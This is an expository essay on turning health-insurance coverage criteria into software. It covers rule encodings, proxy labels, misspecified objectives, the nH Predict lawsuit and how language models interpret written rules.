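Clinicians are best placed to estimate *p*, and they can describe what *L* involves. Their medical training does not teach them how much of other people's premiums to spend on lowering a patient's risk of relapse. The 35 clinicians who voted for the rule may have thought that patients like this one usually need a bed, or that wrongly refusing a bed is much worse than wasting one. Only the first is a clinical judgement, so a payer could not cite the 70% as professional consensus. It would have to ask clinicians for the forecast and the weighting separately.

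There is a case for letting experts decide how to weigh wrongful denials against wrongful approvals, as they have made such judgments for others before. They see the consequences of both errors, while healthy people who pay premiums may underestimate their chance of ever needing treatment. But a weighting set by clinicians alone would reflect the outlook of people who treat patients and do not pay for the treatment. If the payer set it alone, it would reflect the outlook of those who pay for treatment but do not provide it.

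Dividing the work seems better than either. Steingrüber and Baum split setting an AI system's constraints into three steps: identifying the relevant reasons, judging their strength, and combining them into a verdict. They suggest that experts and the public could take different steps. In the residential case, clinicians would list the risks and estimate *p*, while patients and premium payers would negotiate the ratio of *L* to *K* within the limits of the law and the contract. The division will never be perfectly clean, because deciding what counts as a relapse involves values, and a clinician who wants the bed approved can always raise the estimate of *p*.

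### Keeping the target apart from the method

A payer that says it "aligned the model with clinicians' feedback" has identified a data source and a training method but hasn't explained what the clinicians were judging or why their judgement should govern. Steingrüber and Baum see this confusion in debates about AI, where people treat training on human ratings or on a constitution as if it settled whose values to use. Experts or the public could supply either the ratings or the constitution.

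The omission is common. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on making language technology behave in socially desirable ways. When they labelled what each paper was trying to align, the most frequent label was "underspecified". Many papers also failed to define the population whose judgements counted. Dönmez and Falenska recommend separating four decisions, which a payer could record like this:

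| Decision | Entry for the residential case |
|---|---|
| What the system should do | Recommend a level of care, or send the request to a reviewer |
| The standard that makes a recommendation right | Clinicians' forecast of benefit, with a threshold that patients and premium payers negotiated |
| The method | Written rules, or a model trained on a panel's ratings |
| The justification | Clinicians know the risks; members bear the consequences and the cost |

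With this record, a critic can object to the threshold without arguing about software, and an engineer can replace the rules with a model without reopening the negotiation.

The record should also name the people the system serves. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment is always a matter of being "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". LaCroix traces misalignment to three sources: the objective may miss the real goal, people may lack the information to check the system, or the system may serve some people at others' expense. Fixing one source can leave the others in place. For example, software that perfectly predicted the decisions of a payer's reviewers and published every step could still serve the payer at the patient's expense.

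LaCroix therefore treats alignment as continuing work for institutions. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, similarly defines it as an ongoing process that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. For a health plan, this means setting a date to review the threshold. Premium payers who rejected the rule when they feared a large increase might accept it after a year if it has added only a few cents a month.

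## Writing the criterion as rules a computer can run

Once a payer has decided whose standard its software should follow, a programmer has to turn that standard into instructions. A clinical guideline might say, for example, "Residential care is appropriate when outpatient care is unlikely to be safe and effective." A clinician can apply this to a patient without defining "unlikely" or "safe", but a program needs exact definitions, so the programmer has to supply the ones the guideline leaves out.

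### From a sentence to a program

The translation takes six steps.

1. Choose the data fields. A program can use only what the request form or the medical record contains. The list of scenarios described earlier counted relapses after outpatient care but not how intensive that care was, so this payer would need another field.
2. Fix the thresholds. "Unlikely" needs a number, or a stand-in such as two relapses. The programmer also has to choose a period, because two relapses in a year mean something different from two in a decade.
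3. Close the open lists. A guideline may mention "an unsafe home, such as one shared with someone who uses drugs". A clinician would add a violent partner without being told to. A program recognises only the listed items, unless the form has an "other" box that sends the request to a person.
4. Order the tests. If the program stops at the first failed test, the order matters. A program that begins by asking whether the patient has tried intensive outpatient treatment may refuse the request without ever checking the home.
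5. Decide what missing data does. A blank under "home" could mean that the home is stable, that nobody asked, or that the software failed to find the answer in the notes.
6. Set the default, which is the result when no rule applies. The recommendation gives one condition under which residential care is appropriate, but doesn't rule out others. A program that returns "not met" in every other case has changed "when" to "only when".

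Choosing a number for "unlikely" also means choosing which probability to compare it with. Suppose outpatient care has a 70% chance of being safe for a patient and a 70% chance of being effective. If the two are independent, the chance that it is both is 49%. With a cutoff of 50%, outpatient care would pass if the program tested safety and effectiveness separately but fail if it tested them together.

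As the previous section showed, the cutoff also depends on how bad a wrong refusal is compared with a wasted bed. If patients and premium payers had agreed to fund the bed whenever the chance of needing it was above 20%, they would be funding it for many patients for whom outpatient care would probably work. The word "unlikely" in the recommendation would then be wrong, and the payer should rewrite the recommendation before anyone programs it.

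### Two encodings of one recommendation

An encoding is a version of a rule that a computer can run. Both encodings below are defensible readings of the recommendation. [V] marks where the programmer made a value judgement. In Encoding A, a test on a blank field counts as false.

```
ENCODING A
A1  unsafe      = (withdrawal = severe) OR (home = drug use)       [V]
A2  ineffective = (relapses after any outpatient care >= 2)        [V]
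A3  if unsafe OR ineffective:  return MET
A4  if any field is blank:     return UNDETERMINED                 [V]
A5  otherwise:                 return NOT MET                      [V]

ENCODING B
B1  treat every blank field as "no" or 0                           [V]
B2  unsafe      = (withdrawal = severe)                            [V]
B3  ineffective = (relapses after intensive outpatient care >= 1)  [V]
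B4  if unsafe OR ineffective:  return MET
B5  otherwise:                 return NOT MET                      [V]
```

The adult in the running example is past withdrawal, has relapsed twice after ordinary outpatient care, has never tried intensive outpatient care, and lives with someone who uses drugs. Encoding A returns MET, while Encoding B returns NOT MET. Either the relapses or the living situation would be enough on its own for Encoding A to return MET.

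| Lines | Encoding A | Encoding B | The judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B2 | Drug use at home makes outpatient care unsafe | Housing is a separate problem, which a recovery residence could solve | Whether the plan should pay for care because of where a patient lives |
| A2, B3 | Two relapses after any outpatient care are enough | Only a relapse after intensive care counts | How much failure a patient should go through first |
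| A4, B1 | A person has to find the missing fact | The missing fact counts against the patient | Who bears the cost of an incomplete form |
| A5, B5 | Refuse unless the record shows a need | The same | Who has the burden of proof |

The unmarked lines, A3 and B4, follow from grammar, because care that fails either test is not "safe and effective". A programmer who carried the "and" over and wrote "unsafe AND ineffective" would be making a mistake, and the program would refuse a patient in severe withdrawal who had never been treated before.

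Neither encoding uses the patient's depression. Leaving it out is also a value judgement, but there is no line of code to mark as one, so a reviewer who checks only the code could easily miss it.

### Programmers who encoded the same law

A speed limit looks much easier to encode than a clinical recommendation. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested how easy a speed limit is to encode in "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", which they presented at a conference covered in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). They gave programmers the speed limits, speed data from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer, and two weeks to write software that would issue tickets. The programmers were computer science students at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), and all 52 worked alone, according to the Oxford Uehiro blog's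 *Strict-ish liability?*.

In *Can We Harness AI?*, Beyer (2023) describes programs written to issue speeding tickets based on sensor readings from a 66-minute drive. The driver rarely exceeded the limit, and never by more than 10 miles per hour. The group told to implement the "letter of the law" issued 498 tickets, and the group told to implement its "intent" issued one. These figures are presumably averages, because individual programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit.

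Much of that range came from how programmers counted offences, which the law had never needed to define. A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading, but the car's computer took them continuously, so each programmer had to decide whether a minute of speeding was one offence or many. Counting relapses raises the same problem. If a patient uses drugs for two months and visits an emergency department three times, a program could record one relapse or three, and the result of line A2 would depend on which it recorded.

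People with more experience also encode the same law differently. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. Even after they had agreed on a common set of terms, only 10–30% of their rules matched fully, and 26–53% matched in meaning. But different rules can produce the same decisions, so these figures don't measure how many cases would have been decided differently.

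Having someone with legal training on the team does not guarantee that the code follows the law. In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues asked 15 teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy code into an advice tool. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The statute lists three kinds of debt that need separate answers, but 13 of the 15 tools gave wrong or incomplete advice about them. Some stopped as soon as a user reported owing child support and never asked about student loans. Only one of the six teams with a law student got the structure right.

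The statute also contains a vague standard, which lets bankruptcy cancel student loans if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". All six law students recognised that the phrase was ambiguous, and five of their teams made it stricter so that they could program it. Several replaced the courts' "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not in poverty. A payer's team could do the same by defining "severe depression" as a recent hospital admission, which is easy to find in a claims database but would exclude many severely depressed patients.

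The participants were students who had at most five hours for the task, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to large commercial projects. Even so, it is worrying that 15 of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their tools to decide cases, whereas none of the law students were.

Similar errors have reached working systems. Colorado's benefits software asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a term that appeared in no statute, regulation or guidance. The law professor Danielle Keats Citron, who publicized the Colorado errors, argues that programmers inevitably alter rules when they encode them, in ways that the public and the courts cannot review. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes wrong rules in benefits systems mostly to mistakes and inattention. Appeals may not catch these errors because,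 Citron observes, hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right.

### Patients whom no rule describes

A faithful encoding can still fail if the criteria don't cover the patients clinicians see. The Medicare Imaging Demonstration tested software that compared doctors' orders for advanced scans with appropriateness criteria. Medical specialty societies had developed the criteria through expert panels, and all participating clinicians' software used the same set. The software could only advise, because the law that set up the demonstration prohibited prior authorization, according to RAND's full evaluation.

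Over two years, 3,340 clinicians ordered 117,348 scans. RAND (2015) found that the software could not match most of these orders to any criterion. A payer using the same software with a default of "not met" would have refused all the unmatched scans, even though no panel had judged them inappropriate. With a default of "met", the criteria would have screened fewer than half the orders.

Such failures are easy to understand because panel criteria are so detailed. One scenario in the manual by Fitch and colleagues describes a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, two diseased arteries that do not include one particular segment, an ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) of 30–50%, a very positive stress test, and low to moderate surgical risk. Software needs all of these facts to find the right row, but an order form may contain only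 a diagnosis. A longer form would fix that. The row itself may also be missing. A sample rating sheet printed with the manual lists only ejection fractions above 20%, so a patient with a weaker heart matches no row, and only a panel can add one.

### How a caution about opioids became a limit

In 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published advice for primary care clinicians who prescribe opioids for chronic pain outside active cancer treatment, palliative care and end-of-life care. *CDC Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Pain* (Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, 2016) gave doses in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), a unit that puts different opioids on one scale. It advised clinicians to reassess the benefits and risks before raising a patient's dose to 50 MME a day, and to avoid raising it to 90 MME a day or carefully justify doing so.

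Software can calculate the dose from an ordinary pharmacy claim. For 90 oxycodone tablets of 20 mg, meant to last 30 days, the daily dose is 3 × 20 = 60 mg. Oxycodone has a conversion factor of 1.5, so this equals 90 MME. The simplest rule is therefore:

```
if daily_MME >= 90:  reject
```

This line leaves out three parts of the advice. It has no exception for a justified dose, because the claim has no field for the doctor's reasons. It applies to cancer patients unless the software also checks the diagnosis. And it tests the dose, but the recommendation was about *raising* the dose. A patient who had been stable on 120 MME for years would fail the test at the next refill of the same dose.

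Insurers and pharmacies imposed fixed limits. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the guideline's three authors criticised "inflexible application of recommended dosage and duration thresholds" and policies that encouraged hard limits and abrupt dose reductions. O'Reilly, in *How the CDC's opioid prescribing guidance went astray*, reports their concern that some patients had suddenly lost their medication and that practices had dismissed others.

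The 2022 revision, *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues), moved the dose numbers from the recommendations to the supporting text. Under the revised recommendations, clinicians should avoid raising a dose past the point where the extra benefit is likely to be small compared with the extra risk. The revision also warns payers, pharmacies and others not to treat the recommendations as inflexible standards, and extends the advice to short-term pain.

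Removing the numbers makes the advice harder to misuse, but a payer that still wants an automatic check has to choose its own cutoff, which it can less easily present as the CDC's. The CDC could also have kept the numbers and specified what a program should do at each one, for example "at 90 MME, ask the prescriber for a reason; do not reject". Guideline authors who expect software to apply their advice should probably include such instructions.

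### Hard rules and discretion

Hard rules have advantages for patients. A clinician can tell from Encoding B that a request will fail before sending it. After a refusal, a lawyer can point to line B3 and argue that it is stricter than the contract allows, which is harder to do with a reviewer's impression or a trained model's score. Two patients with the same recorded facts get the same answer, whoever is on duty.

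The argument for discretion starts from the fact that people wrote most rules expecting other people to apply them. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) point out in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that many laws rely on unstated leniency, which disappears when a machine enforces them perfectly. In their experiment, even with cruise control set to the speed limit, hills pushed the car over it. Most of the students did not want the programs they had written to monitor their own driving.

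Programmers can write some leniency into the rule itself. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. But programmers can write only the exceptions they foresee, so Hartzog and colleagues propose that when an agency automates one stage of enforcement, it should preserve human judgement at another.

A police officer's discretion when enforcing traffic law mostly lets people off, but in health insurance a payer's reviewer can also use discretion to refuse someone who meets the written test. This is a reason to let only clinicians refuse requests, as many payers say they already do. That rule protects patients only if the clinician is free to make exceptions and looks at the case afresh, and a screen that already shows "NOT MET" makes a fresh look less likely.

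### Double encoding, a log and "undetermined"

Competent people encode the same text differently, so a payer can have two teams encode it separately and then compare the results. The comparison should cover the decisions each version produces as well as the code. Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models encode ten provisions of EU law as trees of yes-or-no conditions in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*. Another model matched the concepts in each pair of trees, and a solver (a program that searches combinations of answers) found the smallest sets of facts on which the two encodings disagreed. A language model then turned some of these sets into short stories that a lawyer could assess.

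Encodings with very similar structures still gave different results on many cases, so reading them side by side would not have been enough to find these differences. Some of the differences reflected existing legal disputes. For example, the models' answers were evenly split on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits police from using AI to categorise people by race from biometric data, and legal commentators are also divided on this.

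The same comparison works by hand for Encodings A and B. If every field is complete, they disagree about patients who are not in severe withdrawal and who fit any of these descriptions:

- drug use at home, and no relapse after intensive outpatient care;
- two or more relapses after outpatient care, none of them after the intensive kind;
- a stable home, and a single relapse, which followed intensive outpatient care.

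Encoding A approves the patients in the first two groups and refuses those in the third. Encoding B does the opposite, so it is not always stricter than A, although the running example might suggest that it is. A panel of clinicians could discuss these three kinds of patient in a few minutes without reading any code.

Two teams that encode the same rule can misread it in the same way, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is right. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) argues for checking encoded rules against independent records of real outcomes, using the version of the law in force on the date of each case.

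The payer should also keep a log of interpretations. Earlier work on housing benefits, which the same paper reviews, used legal analysis and interviews to uncover the "micro-choices" in an encoding. A log records such choices while people still remember making them. An entry for line A1 might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source text | "unlikely to be safe" |
| Reading chosen | Drug use at home makes outpatient care unsafe |
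| Reading rejected | Only medical danger counts; housing is a separate matter |
| Reason | Panel members cited relapses among patients who returned to such homes |
| Who decided, and when | Names of the clinician and the programmer; date; guideline edition |
| Effect | Approves some patients whom the other reading would refuse |

An expert's approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language designed so that lawyers can check code against the law it implements. In a test with French lawyers who had taken a two-hour course, seven said they could certify that a piece of code did exactly what a US tax provision required. The researchers had planted a bug in it, and two of the seven found it. They considered this encouraging, given the lawyers' brief training and unfamiliarity with the law. But a payer that relied on a single expert's approval could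 easily have released the faulty code. Experts are likely to do better if they also see what the program decides in particular cases.

The program also needs an "undetermined" result for requests with missing facts, patients who match no rule, and scenarios that a panel rated uncertain. A payer could run both encodings, approve a request when both return MET, and send it to a clinician when they differ. For the patient in the example, a clinician would then decide the two disputed questions, whether the home matters and whether intensive outpatient treatment has to come first.

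If the software returned "undetermined" as often as the imaging software failed to find a match, clinicians would have to review more than half of all requests, and the payer would be tempted to resolve the doubtful ones automatically. The payer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers in time. If an undetermined request becomes a denial at the deadline, the default is still refusal, and the patient waits longer for it.

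## Training or prompting a model to apply the criterion

Instead of writing every threshold by hand, as the programmers of Encodings A and B did, a payer can train a model on past cases to learn the thresholds, or give a language model the written criterion and ask whether a request meets it. Either method leaves the programmer with less work but still involves value judgements, which come from the records of past cases if the payer trains a model and from the model's interpretation of the criterion if it prompts one.

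### What old records teach a model

Developers train a model to predict a label, the answer recorded for each past case. No payer has a file of requests labelled by whether the care was truly necessary, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for necessity.

| Label | What it records | What the model inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Past approvals | What reviewers decided | Their strictness, and whatever criteria applied at the time |
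| Past cost | What payers spent on the patient | The barriers that kept some patients from getting care |
| Past length of stay | When the patient left | Discharge habits, and the cutoffs of earlier payers |

Suppose a payer received 1,000 requests for residential treatment from patients much like the one in the running example and approved 300. A rating panel would have called the treatment appropriate for 700 of the patients, including those 300. A model that refused every request would agree with the payer's records 70% of the time and with the panel 30% of the time. If the developer tests the model on old requests held back from training, it will look reasonably accurate, because the test also treats the payer's denials as correct, including those the panel would have disagreed with.

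Developers could instead train on outcomes, such as whether the patient relapsed within six months. But the records show only how patients did under the care they received, so nobody knows how the 700 who were refused a bed would have done with one. The 300 who got a bed probably differed from them in ways the records don't show.

### Cost in place of need

The best-known example of a bad proxy in health care comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The paper examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The software scored patients by predicting how much their care would cost, and it did not use race as an input.

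The researchers compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The cost predictions were accurate for both groups, but payers had spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. Removing the difference in health at the cutoff would have raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

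Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the software's manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%. Because the developers did not need a new kind of model, this is good evidence that the label caused most of the problem.

The software allocated extra help and did not refuse anyone coverage, but a payer that judged necessity by past cost would make the same mistake. The patient in the example might have cost little last year because the nearest clinic was two hours away.

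### Objectives that leave something out

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a way for a system to allow for a badly chosen objective in *Inverse Reward Design*. The system treats the objective it was given as evidence about what its designers wanted, and it takes into account the situations they had in mind when they wrote it. In symbols,

P(intended | stated) ∝ P(stated | intended, design cases) × P(intended).

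The first term on the right is the probability that designers with a given intention would have written this objective for the cases they were considering. In one test, the designer had rewarded a robot for crossing grass and dirt to reach a target, but had not considered lava. A robot that took the rewards literally would walk through lava if that route was shorter. A robot using inverse reward design inferred that the stated rewards gave no information about lava, and a cautious planner then avoided it.

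Suppose a payer tells its system to end coverage of nursing care on the predicted day of discharge. The payer may have wanted coverage to end when patients can manage at home, or it may have wanted every stay to match the prediction. If the designers had looked only at simple hip fractures, where both intentions lead to the same decision, they would have written the same instruction in either case. A system that initially gave each intention a 50% chance would therefore still give each 50% after receiving the instruction. When a patient arrives with a hip fracture and an infected wound, the two intentions lead to different decisions, so the system should ask a clinician.

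The answer changes if the designers had considered infected wounds and kept the instruction anyway. Suppose designers who cared about recovery would have done this 10% of the time, and designers who wanted to match the prediction would have done it 90% of the time. The probability that the designers cared about recovery then falls from 50% to 10%.

This method protects patients from a payer's oversights, but if the payer wants to save money at the patient's expense, a system that correctly infers this intention will act on it. The method also requires someone to write a list of possible intentions for the system to choose between.

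*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies systems that pursue an incomplete objective without such caution. In its model, a person cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and the system's objective includes only some of them. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a system that keeps optimising any incomplete objective will eventually reduce the person's overall utility below any given level. In an invented example, a plan divides 100 units of money between savings and nursing care, the result's true value is ln(savings) + ln(care), and the system is told only to increase savings. As it moves the remaining money out of care, ln(care) falls without limit, and the true value falls with it.

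| Savings | Care | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |

The first savings improve results, perhaps because they come from days of care that nobody needed. A payer that ran a pilot from 20 to 50 would see this improvement and might reasonably expand the system, which would then continue past the point where it helps. As care approaches zero, the value falls without limit.

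Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either keeping whatever the objective omits at its current level or letting people revise the objective as the system works. For a payer, the simplest version is to track readmissions and relapses alongside savings, and to stop tightening the criterion when readmissions or relapses rise.

### The dispute over nH Predict

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, Medicare Advantage members and the estates of deceased members are suing over nH Predict, a prediction tool from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. The dispute concerns post-acute care, the nursing and therapy that patients receive after a hospital stay. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million, and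 predicts how long the patient will stay in post-acute care and when they should leave.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors' judgement. They say the company set staff a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. For a predicted stay of 15 days, 1% is less than four hours. If the target applied to the average of many stays, staff could have let one patient stay longer, but only by sending others home sooner. The plaintiffs also say that employees refused to give patients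 and doctors the tool's reports because they were proprietary.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies all of this, including the plaintiffs' description of how the tool works, but admits that Lokken's plan did not cover the services he received after the denial. When the suit began, the company told reporters that nH Predict was a guide to the help a patient might need and that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions. Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool, and its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) also denies that the company used nH Predict to make adverse coverage determinations.

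News reports often repeat the plaintiffs' claim that the tool has a 90% error rate. The figure is their estimate of the share of appealed denials that are reversed, and UnitedHealth disputes it. Even if it is correct, it does not measure how often the tool is wrong. If patients appealed 100 of 1,000 denials and won 90 times, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9% to 99%, because nobody has reviewed the other 900. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but their source is a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance.

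The case has moved slowly since November 2023. A federal judge let the plaintiffs pursue breach of contract claims (Clough, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*, 2025) and dismissed all but two contract-based claims, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

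In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance, because they would have paid less had they known that nH Predict would replace the review they were promised. UnitedHealth wanted to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. A magistrate judge allowed this in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), dated September 1, and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts. When UnitedHealth filed its new answer three days after the order, the court had not certified a class, so the case did not yet cover anyone beyond the named plaintiffs.

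Because the surviving claims are about the contract, the outcome may depend on whether members got the kind of review their plan promised. Either the plaintiffs or UnitedHealth could win that argument, regardless of how accurate the predictions were.

### How an accurate forecast can cut off half the patients

Even an accurate forecast can lead a payer to end coverage before a patient would otherwise have left. Suppose a model perfectly predicts the median day on which patients with the same recorded facts would leave if coverage continued. By definition, about half of these patients would stay past that day, so a payer that ends coverage then cuts them off early.

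Suppose ten similar patients would leave a nursing facility after 8, 10, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 22, 29 and 40 days. The median is 15 days and the mean is 18.2.

| Coverage ends on | Patients cut off | Days they would go without coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Day 15 (the median) | 5 | 50 |
| Day 18 (about the mean) | 3 | 37 |
| Day 22 (the 80th percentile) | 2 | 25 |
| Day 29 (the 90th percentile) | 1 | 11 |

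A few long stays pull the mean above the median here, so a model that predicts the mean cuts off fewer people than one that predicts the median. More data would help only if it let the model distinguish patients who need 40 days from those who need eight.

Developers choose between these numbers when they choose how to penalise errors in training. A model trained to minimise the average size of its errors in days learns to predict the median, which treats a day too few as just as bad as a day too many. If the payer decided that a missing day was four times as bad as a spare one (the ratio that gave a 20% threshold for approving the residential bed), the model should predict the 80th percentile. A developer who accepts the default setting is also judging how bad each kind of error is, probably without noticing.

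UnitedHealth denies that it ended coverage at a predicted median, and none of this shows that it did, or that everyone cut off still needed care. Some patients may stay longer than they need to, a possibility that also came up in the argument over Milliman and Robertson's targets for children. But the payer can't tell from the forecast which patients those are. If it used day 15 as a reminder for a clinician to see the patient, the forecast would do little harm.

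Retraining can make matters worse. Suppose the payer ends coverage at the mean of 18.2 days and the patients still there leave that day. The records now contain three stays of 18.2 days in place of 22, 29 and 40, and the new mean is 14.6. If the payer keeps retraining on the latest records and using the new mean as its cutoff, the mean falls to 13.0, then 12.1, and continues towards eight days, the shortest stay in the group, even though the patients are no healthier than before. Statisticians call such records censored, because all we know from them is that the patient would have stayed at least that long. Developers can correct for censoring if the payer has recorded why each stay ended.

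### Giving a language model the written criterion

A language model can apply a written criterion without training on the payer's past decisions. It can also classify a home with a violent partner as unsafe even if the criterion mentions only drug use, which a hand-written rule with a closed list cannot do. When the medical policy team changes the criterion, the model applies the new version from the next request. But the model still has to interpret "unsafe", and different models may interpret it differently.

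In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how much models disagree about written rules. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and asked five open models from three developers whether chatbot answers complied with them. The answers came from a test set of 5,000 real conversations in the WildChat collection. The researchers screened all 56 rules on 1,000 of these conversations, then tested the five most disputed rules on all 5,000.

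For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the tested conversations. This happened in over 85% of conversations for two rules: one requiring an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and one requiring it to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment.

These figures may overstate how much the models disagreed, because a single dissent is enough for a case to count as disagreement. If five models each departed from the usual answer 13% of the time, independently of one another, they would fail to be unanimous in half of all cases (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Many of the rules also have no obvious bearing on an ordinary conversation. It is hard to tell whether a recipe indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit, whereas a payer would apply its addiction criteria only to requests for addiction treatment. The models had 27 to 70 billion parameters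 and are much less capable than the best current ones, which may agree more.

He and colleagues also used a finer measure, the Shannon entropy of the judgements. If *P*(*y*) is the share of judges who give answer *y*, then

D = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*).

For yes-or-no answers, D runs from 0 when all the judges agree to 1 when they split evenly. Suppose five models consider whether the patient in the example meets the condition "outpatient care is unlikely to be safe and effective", and three say yes while two say no. Then

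D = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits.

A 4–1 split has an entropy of 0.72 bits. A 3–2 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits whether the majority favors approval or refusal. A payer that tracks only entropy could therefore see that its models agree more each year but miss that they are agreeing on refusals.

### Rewriting the rule, or telling the model how to read it

He et al. tried to reduce disagreement by rewriting the rules. They gave one model 12 sets of instructions for interpretation, adapted from the principles judges use to read statutes, and treated each version as a separate interpreter. A smaller model then proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that produced the most agreement among the interpreters. They tried both prompting the smaller model repeatedly and training it with rewards for agreement and for staying close to the original text.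 The best revisions sharply cut average entropy on the 5,000 conversations.

| Original rule, in short | Revised rule, in short | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
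| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

An average of 0.265 would result if the interpreters split evenly on 26.5% of conversations and agreed on the rest. After the revision, the equivalent share of conversations is 2.7%.

The first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. A recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so every interpreter can pass it under the new wording. Some of the gain in agreement therefore probably came from making the rule easier to satisfy. Seven people checked whether the revisions had changed the meaning, and most found no substantial shift in the versions shown here. The wordings that came from repeated prompting preserved the meaning less well. One turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand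 that every answer include an original song or rhyme promoting safety.

A payer could make its criterion more consistent in the same way, but this might harm patients. If the payer replaced "unlikely to be safe" with "has been in hospital for an overdose in the last 30 days", nearly every model and reviewer would agree about who qualifies, but far fewer people would qualify. He et al. acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

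The alternative is to keep the text unchanged and tell the model how to interpret it. He and colleagues tested 12 instructions, such as following the ordinary meaning of the words or serving the rule's purpose, and gave all five models the same one each time. With no instruction, disagreement was at or near its highest for each of the five rules tested. The right instruction depended on the rule. Most of the 12 helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one had a net benefit, and most of the others created more disagreement than they removed.

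A model still leans towards broad or narrow readings when the instruction is left out. All five models leaned towards broad readings overall, although most leaned towards narrow ones for some rules. The patient in the example fails the policy team's condition of having already tried intensive outpatient treatment if the condition is read narrowly. A broad reading takes the condition's purpose to be saving beds for people who cannot manage with less, and the drug use at home may show that this patient is one of them. A payer that switched to another vendor's model could change how many such patients it approves without changing its criteria.

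In the study, three or four of the interpretive instructions usually captured most of the disagreement. A payer could therefore cheaply run each contested criterion under a narrow reading, a broad one and one or two others, and see which patients' results change.

### Ambiguity collapse and the case for consistency

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to treating disagreement between models as noise. In their view, models disagree in 85% of cases about what counts as humanity's benefit because reasonable people disagree about it too. If a model settles such a question by itself, the result is ambiguity collapse. They argue that the problem would remain, and might be worse, if every model gave the same answer, because nobody would suspect that a choice had been made.

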